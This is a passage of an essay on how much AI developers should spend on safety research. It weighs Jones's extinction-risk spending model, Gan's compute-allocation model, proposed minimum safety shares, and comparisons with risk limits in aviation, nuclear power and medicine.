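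Public opinion is a more plausible explanation for decisions made by elected politicians. Abbott turned against new data centers during a local backlash and an election campaign. Trump signed the White House accord five weeks before the midterms, while AI was rising on the list of issues Americans wanted Washington to address. The break-ins were also recent, so both they and public opinion may have contributed to the accord.

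Developers seem to respond mainly to incidents and to their own staff, while politicians seem to respond more to what they think voters will punish. If that is right, developers may become less cautious after several months without an incident, even if the public is as worried as before.

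## How much effort on safety would be proportionate

Devoting about 3% of staff and 6% of research computing to safety does not prove neglect, even for a technology whose makers call it potentially catastrophic. A hospital can spend a tiny part of its budget on fire safety without neglecting it, if sprinklers and alarms are cheap and work well. The right amount depends on how large the risk is, how much additional work would reduce it, and how else people would use the money, staff or processors.

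The usual rule in economics is to keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. If *p*(*x*) is the probability after spending *x* dollars and *L* is the loss, the total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. It is lowest where

−*p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1,

and −*p*′(*x*) is how much the probability falls with one more dollar.

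Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. An extra $1 billion of safety work that lowers its probability by 0.02 percentage points prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the work lowers the probability by only 0.005 percentage points, it prevents $500 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

The condition depends on how quickly research lowers the probability, not on how high the probability is. A 2% risk justifies a lot of safety research if that research could cheaply halve it. A 50% risk that research can't reduce is a strong reason not to build the system, but it doesn't justify any safety research.

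The proportionate amount also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that would bear only a hundredth of the damage has no financial reason to spend another dollar on safety unless that dollar prevents at least $100 of harm. A safety budget that makes sense for its shareholders could therefore be far too small to protect everyone else.

### Jones's estimate, and a problem with it

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). He derives the condition

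*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*,

where *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which *δ* falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year ($56,000). The right-hand side is then

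0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or 1.8%.

In dollars, 1.8% of $56,000 is about $1,000 per person. Raising that by 1% costs $10 and lowers the 1% risk by 0.01% of its value, or one in a million. A millionth of $10 million is $10, so the last $10 spent buys $10 worth of safety. If spending were a tenth as effective, the right amount would be about $100.

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which people have ten years to prepare and can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The table shows his results when one assumption changes at a time. The last row applies his condition for spending nothing.

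| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of it | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of it | 0 | 1% |

When extra spending reduces the risk only slightly, the best amount to spend is zero, because the money does more good elsewhere. The best amount can also be smaller when spending is very effective, because less money is enough to reduce the risk.

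Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The proportionate level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, and was zero in about a third of them. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

However, the larger percentages don't fit Jones's own starting point. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That is more than the $100,000 it would be worth to remove the entire 1% risk, and in the model it removes only a third of the risk, worth about $33,000. The model in the March 2025 version of his paper appears to count what ten years of spending achieve but only one year of the cost. (The $1,000 in the simpler example is likewise a total, so over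 ten years it comes to about 0.18% of income a year.)

If that is right, Jones's baseline assumptions no longer justify any spending, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites two median estimates from a survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%. At 10%, the first dollar buys about $4 worth of safety, and the corrected model again gives 15.8% of GDP a year. The case for enormous spending therefore depends on a higher risk than the 1% Jones assumed, or on more effective ways to reduce it.

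The case for spending more does not depend on concern for distant generations. Jones's baseline counts only people alive today, and including one future generation of the same size raises his uncorrected figure to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They think governments can justify this spending without accepting longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live far in the future.

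Jones's figures also cover more than budgets for safety research. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by doing less business, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Delaying a model also means giving up output, and counts of safety staff don't include that loss.

### Gan's model of a developer's computing

When a developer is short of processors, safety research takes them away from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer divides its computing. At "full speed", 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. With this split, the modelled developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, and the chance of permanently losing control along the way is 75%.

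Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example".

In the model, danger grows as AI becomes more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period. A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39, and halving *H* would lower the probability to 50%. If safety research gets a share *s* of all computing, the developer learns about safety at

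½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

times the full-speed rate. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, because developers also learn by studying models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so tripling safety's share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

A regulator then decides how much customers may lose, which in the main case is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the developer takes computing from customers at a steady rate, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it concentrates the same loss at the start, the probability falls to 51%. Safety gets more than a third of all computing at first, and its share is back at 5% by the time the developer is halfway to its final level of capability. Acting early works better because the knowledge gained reduces risk from then on,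 and because customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure adapted from the AI Futures Project. If such a pause cut the risk only to 50%, the front-loaded plan would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one variant where it continues, a steady plan with the same budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

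Larger sacrifices bring diminishing returns. If only customers make the sacrifice, giving up 11.5% of their services lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 24 percentage points. Tripling the loss to 34.5% lowers it by another 15 points, and doubling that to 69% lowers it by only 6 more. Gan doesn't assign a value to avoiding a catastrophe, so the model doesn't determine which of these sacrifices would be proportionate.

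It does suggest who should give up the computing. With the smaller budget, taking it from customers does less harm if the processors that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months can immediately serve customers, because customers would then lose a lot from a delay to that research. But if capability research takes more than 64% of computing, the computing should come from research instead, because slowing it slightly frees many processors. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that figure, extra safety computing should come from capability research, although the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use.

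### Proposed minimum shares

Other proposals set a minimum share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes that large technology firms and government research funders spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project would require developers to give at least 25% of their computing power to safety research and 70% to outside customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.

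| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One-third | Research and development budget | A list of research problems, plus safety and ethical use in general |
| AI Futures Project, at first | 5% | All computing | Research whose results and most code the company publishes, or computing it donates to safety nonprofits |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% | All computing | The same |

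The AI Futures Project's 25% is much stricter than the one-third because it is a share of all computing, including what serves customers. Under the group's plan, only 30% of computing doesn't have to go to customers, so safety would get 83% of research computing. The group intends this level for when AI can fully automate software engineering, mainly to slow capability research. The starting level of 5% is far milder, but Anthropic may still fall short of it. The 6% of its research computing that goes to safety would be 5% of all its computing only if research used at least five-sixths of the total.

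Bengio and colleagues define safety broadly, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations, and defending society against attacks that use AI. Anthropic counts much less as safety, so comparing its 6% with the third that Bengio and colleagues call for exaggerates the shortfall. They describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is only true if about another third goes to neither safety nor capabilities. They don't derive the figure from an estimate of the risk or of what the research would achieve, so it is better understood as a call for a large change of direction than as a calculation of the best amount.

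The AI Futures Project avoids having to define safety by relying on publication. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. The group acknowledges that companies might keep their best code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

A fixed minimum also stays the same when the danger changes. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds instead. If automated AI research became risky enough to cross one, companies would have an incentive to move resources to safety research, defences for society or useful applications. This fits the spending rule better, but waiting for a threshold delays the extra safety research, which in Gan's model is worth most when developers do it before the danger peaks.

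### Limits used in other industries

The specialists in the study by Saeri and colleagues saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from many separate AI risks. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said in a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable.

Safety limits in other industries support him. American nuclear regulators aim for fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times as high, and damage to a reactor core doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The AI Futures Project cites an aviation limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In the group's own example, each of three companies could run a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. That is about 1 in 73,000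 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a far worse outcome. The group calls its own threshold "enormously high" and says that even this might be extremely hard to meet.

But the comparison is imperfect, because the probabilities for AI are specialists' judgments about events that have never happened. Engineers can check whether an aircraft design comes close to one in a billion by testing parts thousands of times and learning from past crashes. The units also differ, because the aviation limit applies to each flight hour and airlines fly many aircraft at once. If a type of aircraft flew 10 million hours a year, the limit would allow, on average, one crash from a given kind of failure every 100 years.

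A limit on risk also doesn't determine what share of spending should go to safety. An aircraft maker has done enough once it meets the limit, whether that takes a small part of its budget or more than half. Such limits would support delaying an AI model until its developer can show that the risk is low, however much the developer spends on safety research.

Medicines may be the better comparison, because regulators weigh each drug's harms against its benefits instead of applying one limit to every drug. They accept side effects from a cancer treatment that they would not accept from a headache pill. A similar approach to AI could allow considerable risk in return for large benefits. But patients usually choose to take a medicine, whereas everyone would share the risk of losing control of AI. Drug companies must also produce evidence of a drug's harms and benefits before selling it, and no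 general American law requires the same of frontier AI developers.

### Reasons not to demand a larger share

People can worry about AI without wanting more technical safety research. Someone who fears for her job or her privacy gains little from a better understanding of how models work internally. When pollsters make Americans choose, most prefer safety standards or slower development, and a government could provide both without changing any company's research budget. Polls therefore can't show what share of computing safety research should get. They are more relevant to research on human control of AI. Most adults want the government to prioritise such control, and Bengio and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems.

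Safety research may be short of breakthroughs and people rather than money. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more computing power, and that some may require breakthroughs that don't come in time. The field also has few people. If 1% of American GDP went to the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies, each person would have about $830 million a year to spend. Well before funding reached that level, extra money would mostly raise salaries or pay for weak projects.

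The shortage of researchers is a good argument against spending Jones's sums on research next year, but a weaker defence of current budgets. OpenAI's superalignment team had the researchers but not the processors it asked for. The shortage is also partly a result of low past spending, since people train for jobs they expect to exist, and so it is a reason to start early and expand steadily.

Safety work can also speed up capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mix of the two. In its projections, giving 25% of computing to safety advances capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability research. That would effectively double the 5% the plan allows for it, so some of the intended slowdown would be lost.

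Gan finds that uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capability matters more than uncertainty about how productive it is. With the 11.5% budget, a regulator who had to choose a fixed split of computing without knowing whether this side effect exists could end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. If there is no side effect, not knowing how productive safety work is adds at most 0.15 points. A regulator who knew about the side effect would put more computing into safety, because customers would get better models sooner and could give up more computing within the same budget.

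Faster progress could also leave governments less time to prepare, which Gan doesn't count as a cost in the model. The objection is strongest against work such as teaching models to follow instructions, and much weaker against testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting models from theft, which do little to make the next model more powerful.
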